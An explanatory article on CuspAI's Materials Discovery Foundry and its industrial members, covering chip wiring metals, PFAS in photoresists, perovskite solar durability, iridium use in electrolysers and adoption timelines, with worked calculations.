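JSR and Fujifilm supply photoresists, the light-sensitive films used to print a chip's pattern. Qnity, formerly DuPont's electronics business, sells polishing pads and patterning chemicals, and Resonac specialises in packaging materials. The member listed as "Merck" is almost certainly the German company, which has a large electronics business, not the American drug company. Fujifilm looks forward to "a new model for innovation in materials R&D", Resonac offers its "materials perspective", and Qnity hopes to speed up innovation in electronics. No statements from JSR or Merck appear alongside these.

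Universal Display makes light-emitting materials for OLED screens. When electricity excites the molecules, about a quarter of the excited states can emit light easily. The rest have a combination of electron spins that normally prevents it, so an ordinary molecule loses that energy as heat. Adding a heavy atom such as iridium to the molecule lets nearly all the excited states emit light. Julie Brown, the company's chief technical officer, hopes the Foundry will open up opportunities "across the broader field of organic electronics". She doesn't mention replacing iridium, though Universal Display would be an obvious member to try it.

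### Which Samsung joined

Samsung is a group of companies, and the launch announcement doesn't specify which one joined. Samsung Ventures, the group's investment arm, bought shares in CuspAI in 2025, but the member may be a different Samsung company. Samsung Electronics seems most likely, because it makes memory chips and processors and has a research institute that works on materials. Samsung Display and the battery maker Samsung SDI could also use MIRA for quite different products.

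Samsung doesn't appear to have made a public statement in English about the Foundry, so the best-known chipmaker on the list has made no visible commitment. It may be quiet because it habitually keeps future products secret, though it has been more open about other work, such as the research in Design & Reuse's *Samsung Showcases AI-Driven Semiconductor Engineering Research and Collaboration with NVIDIA*.

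### What CuspAI announced and what reporters added

News reports suggested that the Foundry would replace scarce metals and reduce the energy used to make chips. The aim of replacing metals comes from CuspAI's chief executive, but the energy aim seems to come from a reporter.

| Aim | Where it comes from | Status |
|---|---|---|
| A semiconductor with a chosen band gap | CuspAI's launch announcement | Example of a request |
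| New materials for memory chips | Kioxia | A member's hope |
| Less ruthenium and iridium in chipmaking | Edwards, in an interview | A goal of CuspAI |
| Lower energy use in chipmaking | The introduction to a news report | Not attributed to CuspAI or a member |

Edwards told Bloomberg, in an article republished by The Star, that CuspAI wanted to reduce or eliminate the use of rare metals with supply risks, "such as ruthenium and iridium". He didn't specify which uses or set a date, and no member has publicly adopted the goal. The reporter wrote that making advanced chips takes enormous amounts of energy and that CuspAI was betting AI could improve the process, but didn't quote Edwards on energy.

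GMX's *Jeff Bezos and UK government invest in British startup CuspAI* lists batteries and energy networks among the things that new materials could improve, but a better battery doesn't reduce the electricity that a chip plant uses. GMX also reports that CuspAI calls its software a "search engine for rare materials", which is confusing because the company hopes to replace rare metals. *Jeff Bezos, UK Government Back CuspAI in $450M Funding Round* (Chakraborty, 2026) attributes the phrase to The Guardian.

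CuspAI described its chip work more fully in a review of the year in December 2025, seven months before the launch. It said it had "significantly expanded" its work on semiconductors, and listed logic, memory, wiring, packaging, power delivery and cooling as areas where materials matter. It promised to share more in 2026. John Doerr, one of its investors, told Tech.eu in July that the platform was already "designing next-generation chip materials", but by early December CuspAI hadn't publicly identified any of these materials.

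### Why copper wires get worse as they shrink

Chip wiring is a good example of the problems CuspAI would have to solve, partly because ruthenium is one of the leading replacements for copper. A processor has more than a dozen layers of metal wiring above its transistors, with the narrowest wires near the bottom. Most of the wires are copper, which conducts very well in bulk but has two weaknesses in narrow wires.

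An electron in a large piece of copper travels about 40 nm on average before a collision changes its direction. This distance is its **mean free path**. In a line 10 nm wide, the electron will often hit a wall first. A perfectly smooth wall would reflect it like a mirror, and it would keep its motion along the wire. A rough wall sends it off in a random direction, so it contributes less to the current. A common approximation, a simplified form of the Fuchs–Sondheimer model, is

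*ρ* = *ρ*₀[1 + (3/8)(1 − *p*)*λ*(1/*w* + 1/*h*)]

where

- *ρ* is the resistivity of the metal in the line and *ρ*₀ its resistivity in bulk;
- *λ* is the mean free path;
- *w* and *h* are the width and height of the metal; and
- *p* is the fraction of electrons that the walls reflect like a mirror, so *p* = 0 for very rough walls.

Copper atoms also drift into the surrounding insulator, where they can eventually cause a short circuit. Chipmakers therefore line each trench with a barrier, often tantalum nitride, and a second layer that helps the copper stick. These layers conduct poorly, and they can't shrink in proportion to the trench because a barrier only a few atoms thick may let copper through. Ruthenium atoms bond to each other much more strongly than copper atoms do, so ruthenium may not need a barrier.

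The table compares the two metals in a trench 10 nm wide and 20 nm deep. It uses published values for bulk resistivity and mean free path, and assumes rough walls (*p* = 0). Copper's lining is 2 nm thick on each side and at the bottom.

| | Copper | Ruthenium |
|---|---|---|
| Bulk resistivity (microohm-centimetres) | 1.7 | 7.8 |
| Mean free path | 40 nm | 6.6 nm |
| Space left for the metal | 6 × 18 nm | 10 × 20 nm |
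| Resistivity in the line (microohm-centimetres) | 7.4 | 10.7 |
| Resistance per thousandth of a millimetre | 680 ohms | 530 ohms |

Ruthenium's bulk resistivity is more than four times copper's, yet the ruthenium line has about 22% less resistance. The lining causes most of the copper line's resistance. If copper filled the whole trench, the resistance would be about 280 ohms, roughly half of ruthenium's. Even a lining 1 nm thick would bring it down to about 410 ohms, so a thinner barrier could be a better target for CuspAI than a new metal.

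The result also depends heavily on the wire's width. With the same lining and proportions, the two metals are about equal at 12 nm, and at 20 nm copper has little more than half the resistance of ruthenium. VisionPower's chips have wider wires, so they would gain nothing from switching to ruthenium.

Real lines have higher resistance than the table shows, because electrons also scatter where the small crystals, or grains, in the metal meet. Adding a standard formula for this effect to the one above gives about 1,160 ohms for copper and 890 for ruthenium. This assumes that the grains are as wide as the metal and that their boundaries reflect 25% of the electrons in copper and 50% in ruthenium. Measured reflection rates vary a lot with how a company deposits and heats the metal.

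### How software could look for a better metal

The extra resistivity that rough walls add to a given line depends on the product *ρ*₀*λ*, which is about 24% lower for ruthenium than for copper. A program can estimate this product for a perfect crystal from the energies and speeds of the electrons, without simulating a whole wire, so it can rank thousands of metals and compounds quickly. It could then rank higher those whose atoms are hard to pull apart, since those atoms are less likely to drift and the line may not need a barrier.

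UMA could help with the second step but not the first, which requires DFT or another model of the electrons. CuspAI hasn't said whether MIRA searches for wiring materials this way.

The best candidate may be a compound such as niobium phosphide rather than an ordinary metal. Stanford researchers reported in 2025 that its resistivity falls as the film gets thinner, apparently because its surfaces conduct unusually well, whereas copper's rises. A film 1.5 nm thick had a resistivity of about 34 microohm-centimetres, compared with roughly 100 for ordinary metals at that thickness. The figures in the table are much lower, but they are for thicker metal. SciTechDaily's *Stanford Scientists Discover a Material That Could Revolutionize Computer Chips* (December 2026) reported on wiring research at the university again. CuspAI will have to compete with academic groups as well as with the chip companies'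 own laboratories.

### What a simulated metal must still pass

A chip plant may be unable to use a metal even if its predicted resistance is low. The first difficulty is deposition. The plant usually has to deposit the metal below about 400°C, because more heat would damage the transistors and insulators already on the wafer. To fill a trench 10 nm wide from a gas, a chemist needs a compound that carries the metal, evaporates without breaking down, and reacts on the wafer without leaving much carbon or oxygen behind. The metal also has to fill the trench before the top closes, or there will be a gap inside. The plant could instead deposit a flat film and etch the wires out of it, but not every metal etches cleanly. Ruthenium etches in oxygen, but the process can produce toxic ruthenium tetroxide.

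Ruthenium film also sticks poorly to silicon dioxide, a common insulator, and can peel off when the wafer is polished. A very thin layer of titanium nitride or a similar material can hold it on, but this uses some of the space saved by leaving out the barrier. A simulation of a perfect crystal wouldn't reveal the poor adhesion. The software would have to model the boundary between the ruthenium and the insulator, including its defects and stray hydrogen atoms.

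**Reliability** takes longer to test. A strong current gradually pushes metal atoms along a wire, an effect called electromigration, until a gap opens. Engineers can't wait ten years for this, so they heat the wire to speed it up. For the same current, the test is faster than normal use by a factor of

exp[(*E*/*k*)(1/*T*(use) − 1/*T*(test))]

where *E* is the energy an atom needs to move, *k* is Boltzmann's constant and the temperatures are absolute. If *E* is 0.9 eV, a test at 300°C is about 12,000 times faster than use at 105°C, and roughly seven hours of testing represents ten years. But if *E* is really 0.8 eV, the same seven hours represents only about three and a half years. Engineers therefore test many wires at several temperatures to measure *E*, and also check whether the insulator between the wires breaks down.

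**Contamination** could rule out a metal that passes all these tests. Some metals trap electrons in silicon, which makes transistors leak current. Plants often limit foreign metal to around ten billion atoms per square centimetre of wafer, or very roughly one for every 100,000 silicon atoms on the surface. They may keep separate machines for a metal such as copper so that it can't spread to wafers at an earlier stage. A plant might have to set aside machines for a new metal before it knew whether the product would sell.

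The price of the metal has little effect on cost. A ruthenium film 20 nm thick covering a 300-millimetre wafer weighs about 18 milligrams. Even at $50 a gram, that is less than a dollar, while an advanced wafer costs well over $10,000. Extra processing steps, slower machines and faulty chips would matter far more.

Supply is a better reason to avoid ruthenium. Mines produce only about 30 tonnes a year, mostly as a by-product of platinum in South Africa. If the industry put three such films on a million wafers a month, and only a tenth of the ruthenium ended up on the wafers, it would need about 6 tonnes a year, a fifth of what the mines produce. Recycling would reduce that. Edwards's goal is therefore reasonable, but a shortage isn't inevitable, and chipmakers wouldn't accept much worse wiring to avoid one.

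Getting from the first promising results to mass production often takes ten to fifteen years. IBM was working on copper wiring in the 1980s and sold its first chips with copper wiring in 1998. Researchers were testing hafnium oxide as an insulator for transistors by the late 1990s, and Intel began mass-producing chips with it in 2007. If CuspAI cut the initial search from two years to six months, a twelve-year project would still take ten and a half. Better predictions could save more time later by preventing failures.

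### PFAS in chipmaking

Chipmakers use PFAS, the long-lived chemicals that Kemira wants to remove from water, in photoresists, cooling fluids and seals, among other things. Some etching gases also count as PFAS under broad definitions.

Fluorinated compounds are hard to replace in photoresists. Many photoresists contain a compound that releases an acid when light hits it. During baking, each acid molecule triggers many reactions in the surrounding film, so a small amount of light is enough to change how the film dissolves. Fluorine atoms pull electrons towards themselves, which makes the acid very strong. A replacement compound has to release an acid that is almost as strong and doesn't spread too far, because even a few nanometres of spread blurs the pattern. It must also respond to the right light and leave no harmful residue.

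JSR and Fujifilm have the expertise to test such a replacement, and software can search for molecules that release a strong acid. However, no member has announced a Foundry project on PFAS in chipmaking. Kemira also has not said that its 20 designs are meant for waste water from chip plants, which can contain PFAS other than the three Kemira chose.

### Why rivals would join, and what they would keep back

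Applied Materials, Lam Research and Tokyo Electron compete for many of the same orders, as do Samsung and Kioxia in flash memory. One reason for them to join the same network is that none can introduce a new wiring metal alone. Somebody has to supply the gas that carries the metal, build the machine that deposits it, and find a way to polish or etch it, and a chipmaker has to agree to try it. If MIRA identifies a good metal, a network that already includes all these companies could save months of negotiation.

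The chip industry has a fairly close precedent for the Foundry. In September 2025, Resonac set up JOINT3, a consortium of 27 companies, to develop large panels that connect several chips in one package. Its materials and equipment makers build common prototypes, so they can see how their products work together without necessarily revealing what is in them. The important difference from the Foundry is that JOINT3 has a prototype that every member can test.

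Some members may have joined mainly to monitor the technology. If CuspAI is right about the value of its exclusive data, a company that stayed out could fall behind, and attending a few briefings would be an easy way to reduce that risk.

They would probably withhold the exact temperatures, gas flows and cleaning steps that make a process work, which are hard for a competitor to work out from the finished chip. They would also be careful with their requests, because if Kioxia asked for a metal that could coat a hole of a certain depth, a rival could guess the design of its next memory chip. Private copies of the platform would help, and LG CNS goes further by promising its Korean customers dedicated servers, according to Nam.

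Results from failed reliability tests may be the most serious omission. They would save competitors years of work, so a company that paid for the tests would have little reason to share them. Without them, CuspAI could become very good at finding metals with low simulated resistance but remain poor at finding ones that a plant can use.

Members' commercial interests also conflict. A supplier would like to be the only company selling a new material, while a chipmaker usually wants at least two suppliers in case one has a fire or raises its prices. CuspAI could license a second supplier, but the first would then pay less for the rights. This seems a harder problem than data protection, because better software wouldn't solve it.

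### The American award to SandboxAQ

A month before the Foundry's launch, the US Department of Commerce awarded $500 million to SandboxAQ, an American AI company spun out of Alphabet, to develop materials for chipmaking. *CuspAI, Others Form Materials Discovery Foundry* (LaPedus) mentions SandboxAQ as a company with technology similar to CuspAI's. Nvidia has invested in both companies.

SandboxAQ has clearer public targets. According to *US awards $500 million to SandboxAQ for chipmaking materials research* (Cygnus, 2026), it will work on replacements for PFAS, better catalysts, magnets without rare earths, and batteries that need fewer imported minerals. The magnets and batteries are for chipmaking equipment, not for the chips. The company will also study ways to break down PFAS where it can't find a substitute. New wiring metals aren't among the four areas, so the two programmes may overlap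 less than their descriptions suggest.

The award is slightly larger than CuspAI's $450 million funding round, which also has to pay for work outside chips. In return, the Commerce Department gets a minority stake without voting rights, and royalties if SandboxAQ licenses a material for commercial production. CuspAI's government investors also hold shares, but nobody has said whether they would receive royalties.

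## Hyundai, Henkel and the makers of cars, chemicals and energy equipment

Hyundai Motor Group was a CuspAI customer before the Foundry existed. Quested reported in September 2025, when Hyundai bought shares in CuspAI, that the two were working on "sustainable energy applications". Hyundai Motor Group (2025) announced a formal partnership on 6 November to improve the "efficiency, durability, and stability" of materials for future vehicles. Hyundai didn't name a material, so this could include materials for batteries, fuel cells or paint.

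The companies called their agreement "a framework for their collaboration across multiple domains". Such agreements usually settle matters like confidentiality in advance, so that the partners can add projects later. Some work had evidently begun by July 2026, when Heung-Soo Kim, Hyundai's head of global strategy, said on CuspAI's website that the group "has been working closely with CuspAI".

It's unclear what Hyundai gains by joining the Foundry, since it could already use CuspAI's software. It may get access to laboratories that can test candidates, and closer contact with suppliers such as Umicore, which makes battery materials. Kim mentioned only a general wish to speed up breakthroughs.

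Hyundai's work with CuspAI could plausibly involve hydrogen. Hyundai sells fuel-cell cars, and in October 2025 it began building a plant in Ulsan, South Korea, to make fuel cells and electrolysers, the machines that split water into hydrogen and oxygen. Neither company has linked the plant to CuspAI.

### Henkel and other makers of polymers

Henkel, the German company behind Loctite adhesives and Persil detergent, doesn't appear to have commented publicly on the Foundry, so only its membership is known. Two months before the launch, it was promoting its own use of AI in battery work. According to Afera (2026), the European trade association for adhesive tape, Henkel planned to attend a battery fair to show adhesives that release when heated, so that recyclers can take battery packs apart.

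An adhesive like this has to hold through years of vibration and hot summers, then release at a chosen higher temperature that doesn't damage the cells. A member could easily request this from MIRA, but the request would be harder for the software to meet than most requests for a crystal. A cured adhesive is a tangle of long chains, without a crystal's repeating arrangement of atoms. Its strength depends on how the chains link up, what fillers are in the mixture, and how clean the metal was.

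CuspAI's exclusive data would help less here, because the CSD and ICSD record crystals. The data could still help with small molecules that go into an adhesive, such as the hardener. Simulation is also slow. At the speed of UMA's small version, simulating 1,000 atoms for a millionth of a second would take about 500 days on one chip, and tangled chains can take far longer than a millionth of a second to rearrange. Cruder models that treat groups of atoms as single beads are faster, but CuspAI would need to fit them to each new chemistry.

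Several other members sell polymers and mixtures, so they face the same difficulty. Mike Kesti of 3M hopes to speed up how new materials are "discovered and scaled". 3M had planned to stop making PFAS by the end of 2025, so it has an obvious reason to look for substitutes, though Kesti didn't mention a search for them.

Goodyear has no statement on CuspAI's website. Tyre makers want to replace 6PPD, an additive that protects rubber from ozone but breaks down into a chemical that kills coho salmon. The replacement could be a small molecule, which would suit CuspAI's methods better than a whole tyre, but CuspAI hasn't announced such a project.

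Mitsui Chemicals (2026) explained its reasons for joining more fully than most members did. It expects to gain access to AI technology and knowledge, explore new businesses and build relationships with other members, but it didn't name a material it hopes to make. Mitsui could get much of what it expects from the training that members receive in using MIRA, even if the Foundry never discovered anything for it.

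### Oxford PV, Caelux and the life of a solar panel

Oxford PV and Caelux add a layer of perovskite to silicon solar cells. Perovskites are crystals that share the same basic arrangement of atoms, and the ones in solar cells usually contain lead and iodine.

The extra layer reduces the energy that silicon wastes. A particle of light can free one electron if it has more energy than the band gap, and the surplus turns into heat. A particle of green light carries about 2.3 eV, so silicon, with a gap of 1.1 eV, wastes more than half of it. A perovskite with a gap of 1.7 eV wastes only about 0.6 eV. Red and infrared light below 1.7 eV passes through the perovskite to the silicon underneath. A cell with two such layers is called a **tandem**.

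Oxford PV, which has a factory in Brandenburg, Germany, was the first company to ship commercial perovskite tandem modules, according to AltEnergyMag's *Oxford PV Recognised in 2026 Global Cleantech 100 for Breakthrough Solar Innovation* (2026). Caelux, a Californian company, puts the perovskite on a panel's front glass.

The main weakness of perovskites is durability. Water and heat can break them down, and their ions move unusually easily through the crystal. Manufacturers often widen the band gap by replacing some of the iodine with bromine, but the two can separate in strong light. The patches with more iodine have a smaller gap, which lowers the cell's voltage. In a tandem cell with its layers connected in series, like Oxford PV's, a perovskite layer that produces less current also limits the current from the silicon.

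Faster degradation could cancel the benefit of a tandem panel's higher efficiency. Suppose, using invented figures, that a tandem panel starts at 25% efficiency and loses 1.5% of its output each year, while an ordinary panel starts at 22% and loses 0.4%. The tandem produces more for about the first eleven years and then falls behind. Over 25 years the two produce almost the same amount of electricity, so a buyer would have no reason to pay extra for the tandem. Buyers would therefore want to know the real rates of loss.

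Walsh, CuspAI's chief scientific officer, has studied solar perovskites for more than a decade. Software could search for compositions in which ions need more energy to move, or for molecules that seal the surface. UC Davis' *Machine Learning Accelerates Search for Longer-Lasting Materials for Solar Cells* describes a team led by Marina Leite that already uses AI to look for perovskites that last longer.

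Ed Crossland, Oxford PV's chief technology officer, offered the Foundry his company's "expertise in advanced photovoltaic materials" but didn't mention durability or a particular project. CuspAI's website has no statement from Caelux.

### Johnson Matthey, Topsoe and Umicore

The website has none from the three catalyst companies either, and CuspAI hasn't announced a project with any of them. Their businesses give some idea of what they might want.

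Johnson Matthey, a British company, refines platinum and related metals and makes catalysts from them. It gave up battery materials in 2021, so it would be an odd choice for it to search for a new battery cathode. Umicore, a Belgian company, makes cathode materials and catalysts for car exhausts, and recycles precious metals. It signed an agreement with Microsoft in 2024 to use AI in its battery research, so it isn't relying on CuspAI alone.

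Topsoe, from Denmark, makes catalysts for producing ammonia, hydrogen and fuels. It also builds electrolysers that split steam at around 700°C or more. These use ceramics and don't need iridium, one of the rarest metals on Earth. Johnson Matthey and Umicore sell iridium catalysts for a different kind of electrolyser.

### Iridium in electrolysers: an illustration

Edwards wants to reduce the use of iridium, and GMX mentioned "other high-tech applications" of the metal besides chips. No member has announced a Foundry project on electrolysers, so this example only shows what such a project would involve.

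The electrolysers that need iridium have a **proton exchange membrane** (PEM), a thin sheet of acidic plastic that lets hydrogen ions through and keeps the gases apart. They can produce hydrogen at higher pressure, and with more current through each square centimetre, than the older alkaline type. On the positive side of the membrane, the anode, water turns into oxygen:

2H₂O → O₂ + 4H⁺ + 4e⁻

The hydrogen ions cross the membrane and pick up electrons on the other side to form hydrogen gas. The oxygen step has long been the bottleneck, according to Imperial College London's *Insights from Imperial study could improve green hydrogen production*, and iridium oxide is one of very few materials that can catalyse it in acid.

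#### How far the supply would go

Turbomachinery International (2023) cites an International Renewable Energy Agency estimate that the world's iridium could support 3 to 7.5 gigawatts (GW) of new PEM electrolysers a year. That range corresponds to electrolysers that use 1 to 2.5 grams of iridium per kilowatt and a supply of about 7.5 tonnes a year, nearly all of it a by-product of platinum mining.

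A typical anode has about 2 milligrams of iridium per square centimetre. At 2 amps and 1.9 volts, each square centimetre takes 3.8 watts, so the anode needs about 0.5 grams of iridium per kilowatt. Newer designs can use less. The table is based on iridium supply staying at 7.5 tonnes. Its last column allows for other buyers, including makers of spark plugs and chlorine as well as Universal Display's industry.

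| Iridium per kilowatt | Electrolysers a year from the whole supply | From a quarter of the supply |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 g | 3 GW | 0.75 GW |
| 1 g | 7.5 GW | 1.9 GW |
| 0.5 g | 15 GW | 3.8 GW |
| 0.1 g | 75 GW | 19 GW |

Turbomachinery International compared the iridium supply with a forecast demand of 100 GW by 2030, but didn't make clear whether that meant 100 GW a year or in total. Either way, the forecast now looks far too high, because the world had only about 2 GW of water electrolysers of all kinds in operation at the end of 2024. Iridium would become a limit if the industry grew much larger than it is now.

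Iridium's supply matters more than its price. Hydrogen Central put the price at about $160 a gram, so half a gram per kilowatt adds about $80, while a complete installation usually costs well over $1,000 per kilowatt.

#### Why substitutes are slow or dissolve

A good catalyst has to hold the intermediate products neither too tightly nor too loosely. The usual model has four steps. Water leaves an OH group on the surface, the OH loses its hydrogen, the remaining oxygen atom joins another water molecule to make OOH, and the OOH leaves as oxygen gas. Each step releases one electron. Ideally each would need 1.23 eV, so the electrolyser would run at 1.23 volts.

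On most oxides, however, the energies of OH and OOH rise and fall together and stay about 3.2 eV apart. The two steps between them would ideally need only 2.46 eV in total. Because they need about 3.2 eV instead, at least one step takes about 1.6 eV or more, so some energy is wasted even if the oxygen atom binds perfectly. Real catalysts produce some oxygen below 1.6 volts, because a step that goes slightly uphill can still happen slowly. Many cheap oxides are far from the best binding strength and need much more voltage.

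MIRA could rank candidates by these energies, which are the kind of quantity UMA predicts for catalysts. UMA has no setting for an electrode's voltage, so CuspAI would have to add the voltage's effect separately.

Most of the remaining materials are not durable enough. Nickel and cobalt work well in alkaline electrolysers because they form solid oxides there, but in strong acid they dissolve as positive ions. Titanium survives because an oxide forms on its surface, but that oxide barely conducts electricity. Ruthenium oxide is more active than iridium oxide, but at the anode's voltage it can oxidise further into a compound that dissolves or evaporates. Some of the oxygen gas may also come from the catalyst itself, leaving holes in the crystal that make it easier for metal atoms to escape. The lost metal can then replace hydrogen ions in the membrane, which raises the membrane's resistance.

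A program can estimate whether a solid should dissolve at a given acidity and voltage by comparing its energy with that of its dissolved ions. Persson, CuspAI's adviser, helped develop a way to do this with DFT. The method doesn't predict how fast the solid dissolves. A buyer needs to know this because some solids, such as iridium oxide, dissolve only very slowly.

Using less metal makes the requirement stricter. Suppose an electrolyser has to run for 80,000 hours, or about nine years, and can lose no more than a fifth of its iridium. If it starts with 2 milligrams per square centimetre, it can lose 5 billionths of a gram an hour from each square centimetre, but only 1 billionth if it starts with 0.4 milligrams.

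#### From iridium to ruthenium

Recent experiments have made progress with ruthenium, which the Advanced Photon Source's *Using Machine Learning to Find Better Electrochemical Catalysts* (2024) calls far cheaper and more abundant than iridium. Rice University's *Engineers slash iridium use in electrolyzer catalyst by 80%* describes a catalyst with six ruthenium atoms for each iridium atom. Iridium inside the ruthenium oxide stabilises it. The catalyst was as active as pure iridium catalysts and ran stably at high current and temperature.

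If that cut the iridium from 0.5 to 0.1 grams per kilowatt, the same supply would go five times as far, as in the last row of the table. But this catalyst also contains about 0.32 grams of ruthenium for every 0.1 grams of iridium. Building 75 GW a year would take about 24 tonnes of ruthenium, and mines produce only about 30 tonnes a year. Building 20 GW a year would take a more manageable 6 tonnes or so, though chipmakers may want a similar amount for wiring. CuspAI wants to reduce the use of both metals, so it would probably have to set a limit on ruthenium in its request to MIRA.

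A team at Northwestern University started with experiments instead of simulations, making huge numbers of tiny particles with different compositions on a single chip and testing them quickly. Energy Daily reported in August 2025 that the team had found a material that matched or beat commercial iridium catalysts in the laboratory at a fraction of the cost. About half of the material's metal atoms are ruthenium. CuspAI would need to show that MIRA can find something this method misses, such as a catalyst without iridium or ruthenium.

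Buyers can also avoid iridium by choosing another kind of electrolyser. Most commercial plants use alkaline electrolysers, and Topsoe's electrolysers run on steam. A substitute for iridium is therefore worth only as much as the advantage PEM electrolysers have over these alternatives, and that advantage could shrink.

### How quickly each industry could use a new material

A catalyst for an existing chemical plant would probably be the quickest to adopt. hte can test within weeks whether it works, using rows of small reactors, and many plants replace their catalysts every few years anyway. Operators can also try a new catalyst in part of a reactor before buying a full load. The other uses need longer tests or more approvals. The times in this table are rough estimates for a sample that already exists.

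| Use | First useful result | Slowest test | Other causes of delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catalyst in an existing plant | Days to weeks | Months in a pilot reactor | The plant waits for its next catalyst change |
| Adhesive for cars | Days | Months of heat, damp and vibration | Carmakers' approval; registration of new chemicals |
| PEM electrolyser anode | Days | A year or more, for a nine-year life | Few large plants to try it in |
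| Battery cathode | Weeks | 250 days for 1,000 slow charges and discharges, plus storage tests | Safety tests; new production lines |
| Perovskite solar cell | Minutes for efficiency | Several years outdoors | Buyers expect panels to last 25 years |

Solar cells have the longest wait between the first test result and the last. A laboratory can measure a new cell's efficiency in about an hour. A standard test for panels then takes 1,000 hours, or six weeks, at 85°C and 85% humidity. Engineers designed that test around the ways silicon panels fail, so passing it is weaker evidence that a perovskite panel will last, because perovskites can also fail under light and voltage. CuspAI would help Oxford PV most by predicting which fast test best matches years of outdoor use. To do that, it would need Oxford PV's records of failed panels more than new crystal structures.

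Polymers are hard to simulate, but work on them could still move faster than that suggests, because Henkel can mix and test an adhesive in a few days and so can try many that fail. Hyundai loses much more time on a wrong prediction, because each promising battery material needs most of a year of repeated charging and discharging.

Before Hyundai signed with CuspAI, Kia (2024) announced a four-year project with Hyundai, Hyundai Steel and the battery-materials company EcoPro BM to develop a way of making lithium iron phosphate cathodes that costs less and pollutes less. The companies also want the material to charge faster and work better in the cold. Researchers have known since the 1990s that lithium iron phosphate works in batteries, and manufacturers already make it in huge quantities, so a cathode that MIRA had only just proposed would probably need at least four years too.
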